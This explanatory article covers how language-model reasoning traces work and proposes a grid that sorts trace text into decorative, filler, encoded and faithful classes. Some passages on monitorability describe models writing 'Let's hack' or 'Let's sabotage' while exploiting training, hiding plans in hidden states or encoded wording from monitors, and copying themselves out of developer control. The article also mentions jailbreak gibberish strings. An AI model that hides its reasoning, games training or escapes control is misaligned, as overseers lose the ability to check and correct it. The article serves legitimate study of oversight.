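# Reasoning traces in language models: what counts as a step and how to classify the text

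## How a language model uses the text it writes before answering

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When given a question, many current models first write a passage that looks like reasoning, sometimes thousands of words long, and then give an answer. Researchers call this passage a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a trace. Models that write one usually do better on hard questions, so the trace must help somehow. But some of its sentences may not help, and those that do may help for reasons other than their meaning.

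Take an example, invented for illustration. The question is "A baker fills 7 trays of 12 rolls and drops 9; how many are left?" and the trace runs:

- S1: "We need the total minus the dropped rolls."
- S2: "7 × 12 = 84."
- S3: "84 − 9 = 75."
- S4: "Wait, let me check that."
- S5: "75 + 9 = 84, which is 7 × 12."
- S6: "So the answer is 75."

A reader sees a plan, two sums, a check and a conclusion, but it is harder to tell which of these sentences the model needed to answer. That depends on how the model generates the text and what happens to the text afterwards.

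### One token at a time

Before the network processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare word or a few digits, and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes what follows as a loop. In one run, called a forward pass, the network takes in the token sequence so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, which is appended to the sequence, and the loop repeats with the longer sequence.

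The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score ℓᵢ, its probability is

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how widely the choice spreads. Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token. Sampling draws at random according to p, which is why one model can write different traces for the same question.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the generation loop as xₖ₊₁ = xₖ ⊕ M(xₖ), where xₖ is the sequence at cycle k, M is the model with its selection rule, and ⊕ means appending. The paper compares this process to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board before each reset. The person can do a lot of thinking in ten seconds, but only what is written on the board carries over. In practice, the software also saves intermediate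 results from earlier positions in a key-value cache. The cache saves time but adds no information, because a fresh run over the same tokens would rebuild it exactly.

### Fixed depth and sequential work

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token position, using only the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a calculation can have when each step depends on the result of the previous one. Longer text adds positions that are processed in parallel, but it adds hardly any sequential steps.

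In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models on the longest chain of elementary operations (additions, multiplications, functions of a single number) that a network can perform between one written token and the next. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only 20 operations, while writing one more token and running the network again allows about 11,000 more. A trained model may use far fewer operations than the architecture permits.

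The written token is also the only way for information to get from the last layers back to the first. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that each pass ends by reducing the final hidden state to the choice of a single token, and the next pass starts from that token at the first layer. So the model has to split a long sequential calculation across several passes, each passing its result to the next through the token it writes.

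*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth can, with T written steps, solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. Without those steps, it is limited to shallow, parallel computations. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the number of steps has to grow sufficiently with the length of the question. Logarithmic growth adds little, while linear growth adds power on sequential problems. Both results concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, and they leave open whether training finds such a setting.

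He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the limit directly by training small transformers on a task designed to be sequential. Each input is a string of moves from a group of 60, which combine like the rotations of a solid, and the model must name the combined result. Guessing succeeds one time in 60. Without writing a trace, a two-layer network kept track of about the first 8 moves, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. Networks that wrote the running result after every move reached perfect accuracy at every length up to 128 moves.

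Models sometimes fail at a task in one pass because they never learned to do it that way, not because they lack depth. When He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters the same puzzle in words, none scored above 3% without writing a trace, even on strings of four moves. A network that size should have enough depth for four moves. The models also did no better on variants that a shallow circuit can solve.

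Early measurements on more ordinary tasks show the same benefit from writing. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems like the baker's, when it wrote out steps, and 5.2% after training to answer without them. Writing intermediate results in a "scratchpad" raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%.

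How much computation a model can do in one pass varies between models and has been changing. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, September 2026) covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that sends hidden states through the same layers more than once before the model writes a token. According to Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that current frontier models, including Astra, stay within twice the computational depth of GPT-4.

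Rohan Subramani gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 prompts without letting them write a reasoning trace first. In one, the model had to recall the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question mentioned only the Danube and the model had to work out the capital, Astra dropped to 70% and Sol to zero. On a version that began from Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. The test is informal, and Subramani chose these cases because they were instructive, but accuracy clearly fell as the chains of facts got longer, and Astra can handle longer chains than Sol. Subramani suspects that the looping is responsible, but this is still a guess.

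The baker's problem needs one multiplication and one subtraction. A large network can do far more computation than that without writing anything, so it may well compute 75 without relying on the six sentences it writes.

### The written token and the processing at its position

Once S2 is part of the sequence, its tokens themselves can help the model. The digits 84 are now input, so a later pass can subtract 9 from 84 without multiplying again.

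The text can also help through the internal processing at its positions. Attention lets a layer at one position draw on earlier positions. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) describes how, for every new token, the network uses stored vectors, called keys and values, for all the tokens before it. Those vectors are computed from hidden states and may hold results unrelated to the word written at that position. While the network processes "Wait" in S4, its middle layers could be adding 75 and 9, and the positions of S5 could then use the sum. In that case "Wait" would be useful, but any other word in its place might be too. For this reason, filler, meaning text with no relevant content such as a row of dots, can help some models on some tasks.

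Attention passes results only to higher layers. What layer 10 computes at "Wait" is available at later positions from layer 11 up, but never to layer 1. Through attention alone, extra positions therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A written token enters at layer 1, so the next pass can use every layer to build on it.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, showed that a model can use the numbers it writes in later steps. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to do long multiplication in steps and then overwrote single numbers in its traces. In one case they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result the false carry produces. When they trained the model on traces with only numbers and symbols left, it did about as well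 as before. Some of the numbers also had no effect. When multiplying by 1, the model tended to copy the other factor regardless of the carry. The study used a small model and one rigid format, in which it is easier to tell which tokens hold results than it is in free-flowing prose.

The evidence for internal processing comes from inside the network. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes neurons in later layers that correspond to particular states of a problem and update with each new step. It also reports that models often run several computations in parallel while the text proceeds sequentially.

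### Prompted chains and reasoning models

In 2022, users had to prompt a model to write a trace. Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, and the model continued in the same style. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect from the instruction "Let's think step by step". Both prompts changed what the model wrote without changing its weights.

Reasoning models, which became widely known with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write a trace unprompted because their developers trained them to. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the final answers, and training makes the token sequences that led to good scores more likely. The traces are often long, and in many places the model reconsiders what it wrote, as in S4. Levy and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the only constraint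 on the trace is that it should help the model reach that answer. The trace need not be complete or correct, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it truly describes what led to the answer, is a separate question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think traces remain fairly readable because training on human text still shapes them more than reinforcement learning does, and they expect that this could change if developers scale up reinforcement learning significantly.

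### Answer probability and the forced answer

Many tests of a trace depend on what the model would answer partway through. For a question q, a partial trace s₁, …, sᵢ and a possible answer a, the answer probability is

P(a | q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

that is, the probability that the model gives a if it has to answer at that point. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the ones before it.

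A model normally keeps writing until its trace is finished, so measuring the answer it would give partway through requires an intervention. In a forced answer, also known as early answering, the experimenter cuts the trace after step i, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and adds the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this after every sentence, which gives a trajectory A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no trace. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions and applies the softmax to the model's scores for the four option letters, which gives a probability for each option without sampling.

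Probabilities can show effects of the trace that the answers alone don't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives 75 a probability of 0.55 from the question alone, 0.60 after S1, 0.97 after S2 and 0.99 from S3 onwards. Its most likely answer is 75 throughout, so a list of answers would suggest that the trace had no effect, and only the probabilities show the jump at S2.

A wrong forced answer may be partly due to the unusual text, since a model would seldom write a trace that stops after S1 and goes straight to an answer. Forcing an answer also adds computation because, as Boppana and colleagues note, the model runs a few forward passes between the cut and the answer, with access to all the preceding text. A correct forced answer therefore shows that the model can reach the answer from that point, but the model may not have reached it before the cut, and it may still use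 S2 when it writes the full trace.

### Which sentences of the baker's trace did any work?

Reading the trace cannot show which sentences the model used to reach its answer, because different computations could produce the same text. If a person had written the trace, S2 and S3 would contain the arithmetic, S1 and S4 would be remarks, S5 would be a check that changes nothing, and S6 would repeat the result. For a model, any of these judgments could be wrong. If the model computes 75 while processing the question, it has the answer before it writes any of the six sentences, including the arithmetic. If it can subtract only from a number already written in the trace, it needs S2. S1 might matter more than it seems to, because without a stated plan the model might add the 9. S5 seems unnecessary only because S3 was right. If S3 had given 73, the model could have caught the error in S5.

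Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can identify which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace affects what the model writes later. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 GSM8K problems, then removed earlier sentences one at a time to see whether the model wrote something different at a chosen later point. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each, picking from four earlier sentences the one whose removal had changed the later text. In a problem about a runner's sprints, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was correct about 40% of the time.

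That experiment measured effects on a later sentence of the trace, and a sentence can change what the model writes later without changing the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't directly measure how well people can identify the steps an answer depends on. It does, however, give a reason not to guess what a sentence does from how it reads. In the baker's trace, S2 can instead be tested by deleting it, changing its 84, or forcing an answer just before it, and then checking whether the probability of 75 changes.

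## Four accounts of what that text is

Suppose an experimenter changes the 84 in S2 to 94 and the model then answers 85. The model evidently used the number. But this doesn't show that it first got 84 by multiplying 7 by 12, or that it would have failed the problem without writing anything. People who argue about reasoning traces often make different claims, and a result that supports one may be irrelevant to another. The table applies four common accounts to the sentence "7 × 12 = 84".

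| Account | What it claims about S2 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A report of the computation | The model multiplied 7 by 12, and S2 describes this | The model reached its answer by another route |
| Working the model needs | The model couldn't reliably get 75 without writing S2 or something like it | The model does just as well without it |
| Stored state | S2 carries information that later passes use, in whatever form suits the model | Later passes give the same result whatever stands in its place |
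| Prompt material | S2 makes a correct answer more likely, and its meaning to a reader need not matter | The answer regularly follows the meaning of S2 when someone edits it |

More than one account can be true of the same sentence. For example, S2 might accurately describe a multiplication and also contain a number the model needs.

### A report of the computation

Most people read a trace as an account of how the model got its answer, and many researchers rely on that reading. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers build a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 of 35.

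The assumption is easy to make because a trace can be plausible without being faithful. A plausible explanation convinces a reader and shows a valid way to reach the answer, while a faithful one describes how the model actually reached it. A student who copies the answer 75 from a neighbour and then writes out correct arithmetic has given a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that gives a correct causal abstraction of the computation. A causal abstraction is a simplified description that keeps the important causes and the relations between them. A house's wiring diagram, for example, omits almost everything about the wires, but a person can use it to predict correctly which lamp goes out when someone opens a switch. By this definition, a trace can be faithful without mentioning every operation in the network. The paper breaks this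 definition into four requirements: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

Causal relevance applies to individual steps. If someone replaces a statement with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the statement was irrelevant and should not be part of the explanation.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to result from the stated reasoning and not from something else. The paper's example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may work out the third side correctly, then copy the 32 without mentioning where it came from. The answer then comes from the prompt, even though the steps look like the reason for it.

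A trace is complete if it includes all the critical causes of the conclusion. Barez and colleagues don't take this to require a one-to-one match with the internal computation.

Soundness means that the reasoning follows the proper standards, such as logic or, in a legal case, the law. This is an odd requirement for a report, since a model can reason badly and still describe that reasoning accurately. The paper says soundness is "not a strict requirement" because a model can reason incorrectly, but contradicts this a paragraph later by calling all four properties "jointly necessary". In the July 2025 version, Barez and colleagues defined a faithful explanation as one that is procedurally correct and reflects the model's decision process, and the later text seems to have kept part of that definition. It makes more sense to treat soundness as a measure of how good the reasoning is, and to use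 the other three properties to judge whether the report is true.

In the baker's trace, S4 and S5 would fail causal relevance if the model's answer was already fixed at 75 before it generated them. The whole trace would fail completeness if the puzzle was in the training data and the model had retrieved a memorised answer.

The best evidence for reading traces as reports comes from traces that reveal misbehavior. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models often write things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in the trace when they exploit flaws in their training or manipulate data. A trace written only to look good would be unlikely to contain such lines.

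Barez and colleagues disagree, arguing that a transformer computes many things in parallel, while prose can follow only one line of thought at a time. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may write out a long division while its attention heads simultaneously retrieve the result as a known fact, find it in the multiplication table and compute it. Networks also have redundant routes to the same result, so if one fails, another can take over.

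Sometimes the visible reasoning doesn't support the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 traces that ended in a wrong answer on a counting task. In 434 of them, the final number can't be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces contain no arithmetic or break off early, some contradict the answer, and others endorse a number that appeared before any counting began. Correct answers can also lack support in the trace. One leading model stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to verify the count, and settled on 198, which was correct. Some providers release only a paraphrase of the trace, so part of the mismatch may come from the paraphrasing.

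In response, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes up a less demanding question in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, rather than everything relevant to every decision. METR finds it more helpful to think of the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about the model's reasoning. METR thus defends the usefulness of traces but gives up the claim that they are full reports.

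Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to expect a model to explain itself more accurately than people do, even though people often misreport their own reasons. First, in critical fields, others can check what people say against documents and other direct evidence. Second, developers can train a model, even by accident, to keep its real thoughts apart from its stated ones, which people don't normally learn to do. Third, researchers are allowed to inspect a model's internal states, but nobody has the right to do that with a person's mind.

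### Working the model needs

A trace can matter to the answer even if it poorly describes how the model reached it. Korbak and colleagues say a model might put useful reasoning into text out of necessity, because it can't complete the task without writing, or out of propensity, because it tends to write its reasoning out even when it could manage without. A large model solving the baker's problem writes out of propensity. Necessity explains the writing of the small transformers to which He and colleagues gave a puzzle with up to 128 moves, since those networks lost track of long sequences unless they wrote down the running result.

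The argument for necessity starts from the transformer architecture, in which information can get from the last layers back to the first only through the written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that once a task is hard enough, a transformer has to keep its intermediate results in the trace. They add that, by default, people can understand the trace. This second claim rests on training rather than architecture. Models that train on human text acquire a habit of using words roughly as people do, which Korbak and colleagues call a natural language prior.

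Whether a trace is necessary also affects what we can conclude from a harmless-looking one. If a model can't plan a data theft without writing the plan down, then a trace without such a plan is some evidence that there is none. If the model merely tends to write its plans down, a harmless-looking trace proves little, because the planning could have taken place inside the network. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between a trace as computation, which helps produce the answer, and a trace as rationalisation, which the model writes after settling on one.

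The same model can do both, depending on how hard it finds the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step of its trace, cut everything after that step, and let the model continue. If the model then reached a wrong answer, the step was load-bearing, meaning that changing it changed the result. If the model ignored the error and still got the right answer, the step was decorative, at least for that problem.

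With Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the inserted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school math problems), 22.3% on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The error led to wrong answers more often on the tests where the model's ordinary accuracy was lower. That accuracy was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard.

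These figures alone don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type, because Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the school math problems (GSM8K) and inserted false statements in the other two sets. They therefore also tested false statements in GSM8K traces and altered numbers in the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard. The false statements led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time and the altered numbers 64.5% of the time, so difficulty clearly matters in addition to the type of error.

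That is good evidence that traces influence answers more on harder problems, but it doesn't quite show that the model needs them. A model may follow a false step that it never needed, as a person who knows the way may still be misled by a wrong road sign. Showing necessity requires removing the trace and checking whether the model fails. Jia and Mu also distinguish between needing a trace and letting it constrain the answer, and they state explicitly that their test measures whether the text is load-bearing, not whether it is faithful. Their three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and "difficult" here means difficult for the model being tested.

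Korbak and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. If a model has to write to complete a task, some information must pass through the text, but a reader may not understand it, and it may leave out what a monitor needs to see. A model might write down only the harmless part of a plan. As models learn to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write, and models designed to reason in hidden states may not need to write at all. Korbak and colleagues respond that many severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning, but they leave open whether the most serious ones do.

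Barez and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that on hard tasks the trace may naturally be a cause of the answer, and they recommend judging faithfulness task by task instead of assuming it is always absent.

### Stored state

Even if the model needs the text, a reader may misunderstand the text's function. Levy and colleagues call their view State over Tokens. It builds on the generation loop xₖ₊₁ = xₖ ⊕ M(xₖ), in which the token sequence xₖ is all that carries over from one pass to the next. In computing, information with this role is called a state. It holds what the process needs to continue, unlike a log, which records what has happened.

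The forgetful person at the whiteboard would write for the next round and might use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. Someone who read the board as a set of notes could easily misunderstand what was going on.

Levy and colleagues make the point precise with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems. It begins with C₀ = 1, and each later number follows from all the earlier ones:

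Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

A simple function can stand in for the language model. It reads the numbers written so far, computes the next one and appends it. To reach the sixth number, it writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. The last step is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42, so the function used every earlier number on the list. But the list doesn't explain how the function got 42, because it contains the results and not the rule, and a different rule could have produced the same list. The list may also leave out some results. A function that computed two numbers at each call and wrote down only the second would write 1, 5 and 42, and would have to recompute the missing ones at each call.

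In their second example, the function adds 10 to every number before writing it down, so the sequence becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step the function subtracts 10 from what it reads, computes the next Catalan number, and adds 10 again. At the end it subtracts 10 from the last entry and reports 42. The process still works, but a reader who takes the written numbers for Catalan numbers is wrong about every one. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise be a model's code for something else.

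This view is attractive because it reconciles three observations that seem to conflict: the text helps the model, it can often pass for a logical derivation, and it does not reliably describe the computation. Levy and colleagues state the last point more strongly, writing that the tokens "are not a faithful explanation", but the studies they cite show only that traces are unfaithful in many cases.

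The Catalan examples show that language models could use private codes, but not that they do. There is some evidence that they don't for simple numbers. The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained to multiply treated an altered carry digit as a digit. Levy and colleagues themselves consider it possible that training on human text leads models to store information in line with the text's ordinary meaning. An elaborate code would go against the patterns in the training data or require extra computation.

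Levy and colleagues still leave open whether natural language can serve as both a state and an explanation. The tokens would have to hold whatever best helps the next pass and also show a person what the model is doing, and the best text for one purpose may be poor for the other. Training that rewards only the final answer favours text that works as a state.

### Prompt material with no meaning for the reader

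In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) go further and ask researchers to stop calling the text reasoning or thinking. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". Their objection applies to the raw text a model writes before its answer and to readers who treat that text as showing what goes on inside the model. It doesn't apply to commands the model sends to other software, which that software must be able to interpret, or to research on how the tokens help the model.

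They argue that training on final answers alone does nothing directly to make the trace valid. In their experiments, small models learned to solve mazes even from traces that belonged to other mazes. They also point to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its traces. They report that when DeepSeek retrained it on readable English examples, accuracy fell, with no measured gain in the validity of the traces.

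They are especially critical of the "aha moment" that DeepSeek highlighted in its R1 paper. A person who says "aha" has usually just understood something. They argue that no such inner change carries over in the model, because the next pass differs from the one before only by one more token in its input. This argument is weaker than it seems, because it applies equally to the 84 in S2, which a later pass can certainly use. Whether the word "aha" affects what follows can't be determined from the architecture alone.

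What do the tokens do, then, if they don't express reasoning? Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating them as additions to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, some added text PA may raise the chance of success:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here LLM(x) is what the model writes after x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. Training amounts to learning a function PA = f_θ(T, LLM), with learned parameters θ, that finds a helpful addition for each task. The formula doesn't require PA to make sense to a person. Attackers have found gibberish strings that get models to break their safety rules, which shows that unreadable text can have strong and specific effects.

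The authors call this idea speculative. It is also very general, because the inequality holds whether PA is a row of dots that happens to help or a correct calculation that the model goes on to use. It therefore doesn't explain why the text helps. Kambhampati offers a more definite hypothesis in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), where he describes the process as "approximate retrieval" from the training data, closer to matching patterns than to reasoning. In this account, the tokens work like muttering to oneself to jog one's memory, which may succeed with almost any related words.

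Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would", referring to the OpenAI model that in May 2026 solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He invited doubters to look at the chain of thought, which he said OpenAI had released. Quanta notes that the company instead released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. Readers outside the company therefore can't check his description against the original text. An earlier study by Apple researchers found that reasoning models broke down on fairly simple tasks, but Bubeck dismissed this as the result of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

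The proof is evidence against a crude version of the retrieval hypothesis, because no finished solution existed for the model to retrieve. Kambhampati doesn't dispute the achievement, and his idea allows a model to combine familiar kinds of steps in new ways. A correct proof shows that the result is right, however the proof was produced. But a model has to build a long proof over many passes, and intermediate results have to get from one pass to the next. At least some of the text must therefore carry mathematical content, though in principle it could be in a form no reader would recognise.

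Kambhampati and colleagues could accept that, because their thesis is milder than their wording suggests. They claim only that the tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret, that any such meaning may be a coincidence inherited from human training text, and that users shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer. They want users to check the answer itself instead. That is sound advice where a checker exists, as in mathematics and programming, but it is less help to someone who wants to know why a model made a recommendation that nobody can easily verify.

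### Whether use implies meaning

If editing a sentence changes the answer, the model has used the sentence. Korbak and colleagues would add that, by default, the model used it in roughly the sense a reader would give it. Levy and colleagues and Kambhampati and colleagues deny that using a sentence implies using it in that sense.

A simple editing test can't decide between these accounts, as the Catalan function shows. Changing the 14 in the ordinary sequence to 15 makes the function return 44 instead of 42, and changing the 24 in the shifted sequence to 25 also makes it return 44. An experimenter who checks only whether the answer changes will conclude that it depends on both sequences, although a reader can take only one of them literally.

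A stricter test is to predict which wrong answer will appear. Someone who reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 25 literally and applies the Catalan formula will expect 1,024. The function gives 44, which shows that the numbers don't have their literal meaning. The small multiplication model passed this kind of test, since its wrong product was the one that follows from the altered digit.

Prose is harder to test in this way, because a sentence like "Wait, let me check that" doesn't imply any particular answer. Jia and Mu offer some indirect evidence. When their models went wrong after an inserted error, the continuation repeated words found only in that error more often than when the models ignored it. That suggests the models used the content of the false step and weren't just disrupted by unusual text. It doesn't show that they understood the step as a reader would. For now, the evidence that models use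 text according to its ordinary meaning is stronger for written numbers in calculations than for the sentences around them.

### Whether a partial record can be a true one

All sides agree that traces leave things out, but they disagree about whether the omissions make a trace false. The ordinary Catalan sequence omits the rule and every multiplication, so it is a poor explanation of 42. It is still an accurate list of intermediate results, because the function computed and used each number in it.

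Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, believe that much of the pessimism about traces confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness, since a few lines of prose can't describe a computation spread over a whole network without losing detail. They object to experiments that plant a hint in the prompt and count a trace as unfaithful whenever the model follows the hint without mentioning it. In their own tests, part of the hint's effect on the answer still passed through traces that never mentioned it. They argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, though they don't claim that all traces are faithful.

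Barez and colleagues cite this work and grant that such experiments can overstate the problem, though they consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness dangerous. They don't require a trace to include every detail either, so the two papers are closer in principle than their titles suggest. When a model writes out a coherent method but partly relies on a remembered shortcut, they call the trace "lossy, not false" and consider it useful once someone has validated it. They call a trace "actively misleading" only when it presents one decision process but the model used another.

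The difficult cases are those where the missing item decided the outcome. Suppose the baker's problem came with a note reading "answer key: 75", and the model wrote S1 to S6 without mentioning it. The note may have influenced the model through those sentences, for instance by steering it towards subtracting the 9, in which case the trace is an incomplete record of the one route the model took. Or the model may have done the arithmetic and copied the key in parallel, in which case the trace records only the arithmetic. Zaman and Srivastava admit that their method can't distinguish the two situations.

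Changing the note to "answer key: 57" shows the difference. If the key can override the arithmetic, the model may now answer 57, which no reader of the original six sentences would have expected. Every statement in the original trace could be true of something the model did, but the trace would still fail as an explanation because it omits the cause a reader would need to know to predict the new answer. That omission might not matter for a monitor looking for signs of sabotage.

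## The classes proposed for intermediate text

A trace that leaves out an answer key may still contain sentences the model used, so judging the whole trace at once shows little about its parts. A researcher can classify each part by asking three questions in this order.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Would the answer, or its probability, change without this text? | Decorative | Ask the next question |
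| Does the effect depend on which tokens stand there? | Filler computation | Ask the next question |
| Does it work through their ordinary meaning? | Encoded | Faithful working |

The order of the questions matters because neither idle remarks nor useful filler has an effect that depends on its tokens. Someone who started with the second question would put them in the same class, even though the filler has an effect and the idle remarks don't.

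### The baker's trace in each class

The class of a text depends on the model as well as the words, so the baker's six sentences could belong to any of the four classes. The probabilities here are invented.

Suppose a large model gives 75 a probability of 0.99 straight after the question and still 0.99 after S6. The trace is then decorative, but it may still be an accurate account of the model's work, because the model could have done both sums internally before writing them out. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning the model does use can be unfaithful.

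A weaker model might give 75 a probability of 0.30 without a trace and 0.90 with one. If it also reaches 0.90 when a row of dots replaces the trace's six sentences, the gain came from the extra positions rather than the words. The trace is then filler computation, even though it looks like arithmetic.

If the probability stays at 0.30 with the dots, the model depends on something in the tokens themselves. The experimenter could then reword the trace without changing its meaning, for example by writing S2 as "seven trays of twelve make 84". If the probability drops back to 0.30, the model was probably relying on something that a reader doesn't get from the sentences, and the trace is encoded.

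If the probability stays at 0.90 after rewording, and changing 84 to 94 throughout changes the model's answer to 85, then the model is using the number as a reader would, and the text counts as faithful working. This label describes how later passes use the 84, not how the model first got it.

### Borderline cases

Filler computation occurs. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), some recent models do better on questions that chain several facts when irrelevant tokens come before the answer, without any training for this. But the second question doesn't always have a clear answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares two kinds of filler in a large Qwen3 model on a task about counting variables. Filler made of animals helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped only a little, although both were irrelevant to the task. So the choice of tokens mattered,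 but not because they carried part of the solution.

The third question has a similar problem, since an answer of "encoded" doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a cautious style might lead a model to imitate a more careful writer, and so to answer better. "Wait, let me check that" might help in this way even if no check follows. They didn't test the idea, and they note that Wei and colleagues had found evidence against it. If it were true of some model, the sentence would count as encoded under a strict reading of the grid, because the model would be using the sentence's tone and not what it states. The gibberish strings that make a model break its safety rules would also count as encoded.

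### Schemes close to the grid

The first three classes go back to Lanham and colleagues, who listed three ways a trace could be unfaithful. The model might write the trace after the answer is settled, use the extra tokens for computation it doesn't reveal, or encode information in the wording in a way people can't understand. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same three as "pathologies" of a model.

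Two other schemes, which circulated among AI safety researchers in 2025, assume that a person or another model, called the monitor, reads the trace to catch bad behavior. One sorts reasoning by how much the monitor can see. It runs from reasoning that stays in hidden states and never becomes text, through partly visible reasoning and reasoning that is visible but encoded, to reasoning in plain view that still misleads the monitor, for instance because it is a justification made up afterwards.

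The other scheme starts with something that affects what the model does, such as a number or an arithmetic operation, and classifies the trace by whether it carries that factor. If neither the tokens nor the processing at their positions contains the factor, the trace is post-hoc. Otherwise, the trace is either legible or illegible to the monitor. An illegible trace is encoded reasoning if replacing its tokens would change the computation, and filler computation if not.

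That is very close to the grid. Both schemes also allow for readable text that describes something harmful. If S1 were "I'll overstate the count so the baker runs short" and the model acted on it, the sentence would be legible and count as faithful working, but neither label means that the model is behaving well.

### A model, a trace, a step or a token

Other schemes are harder to compare because they classify different things. Liu and colleagues assess a model's habits over many questions. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) sorts whole traces, separating post-hoc reasoning from "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

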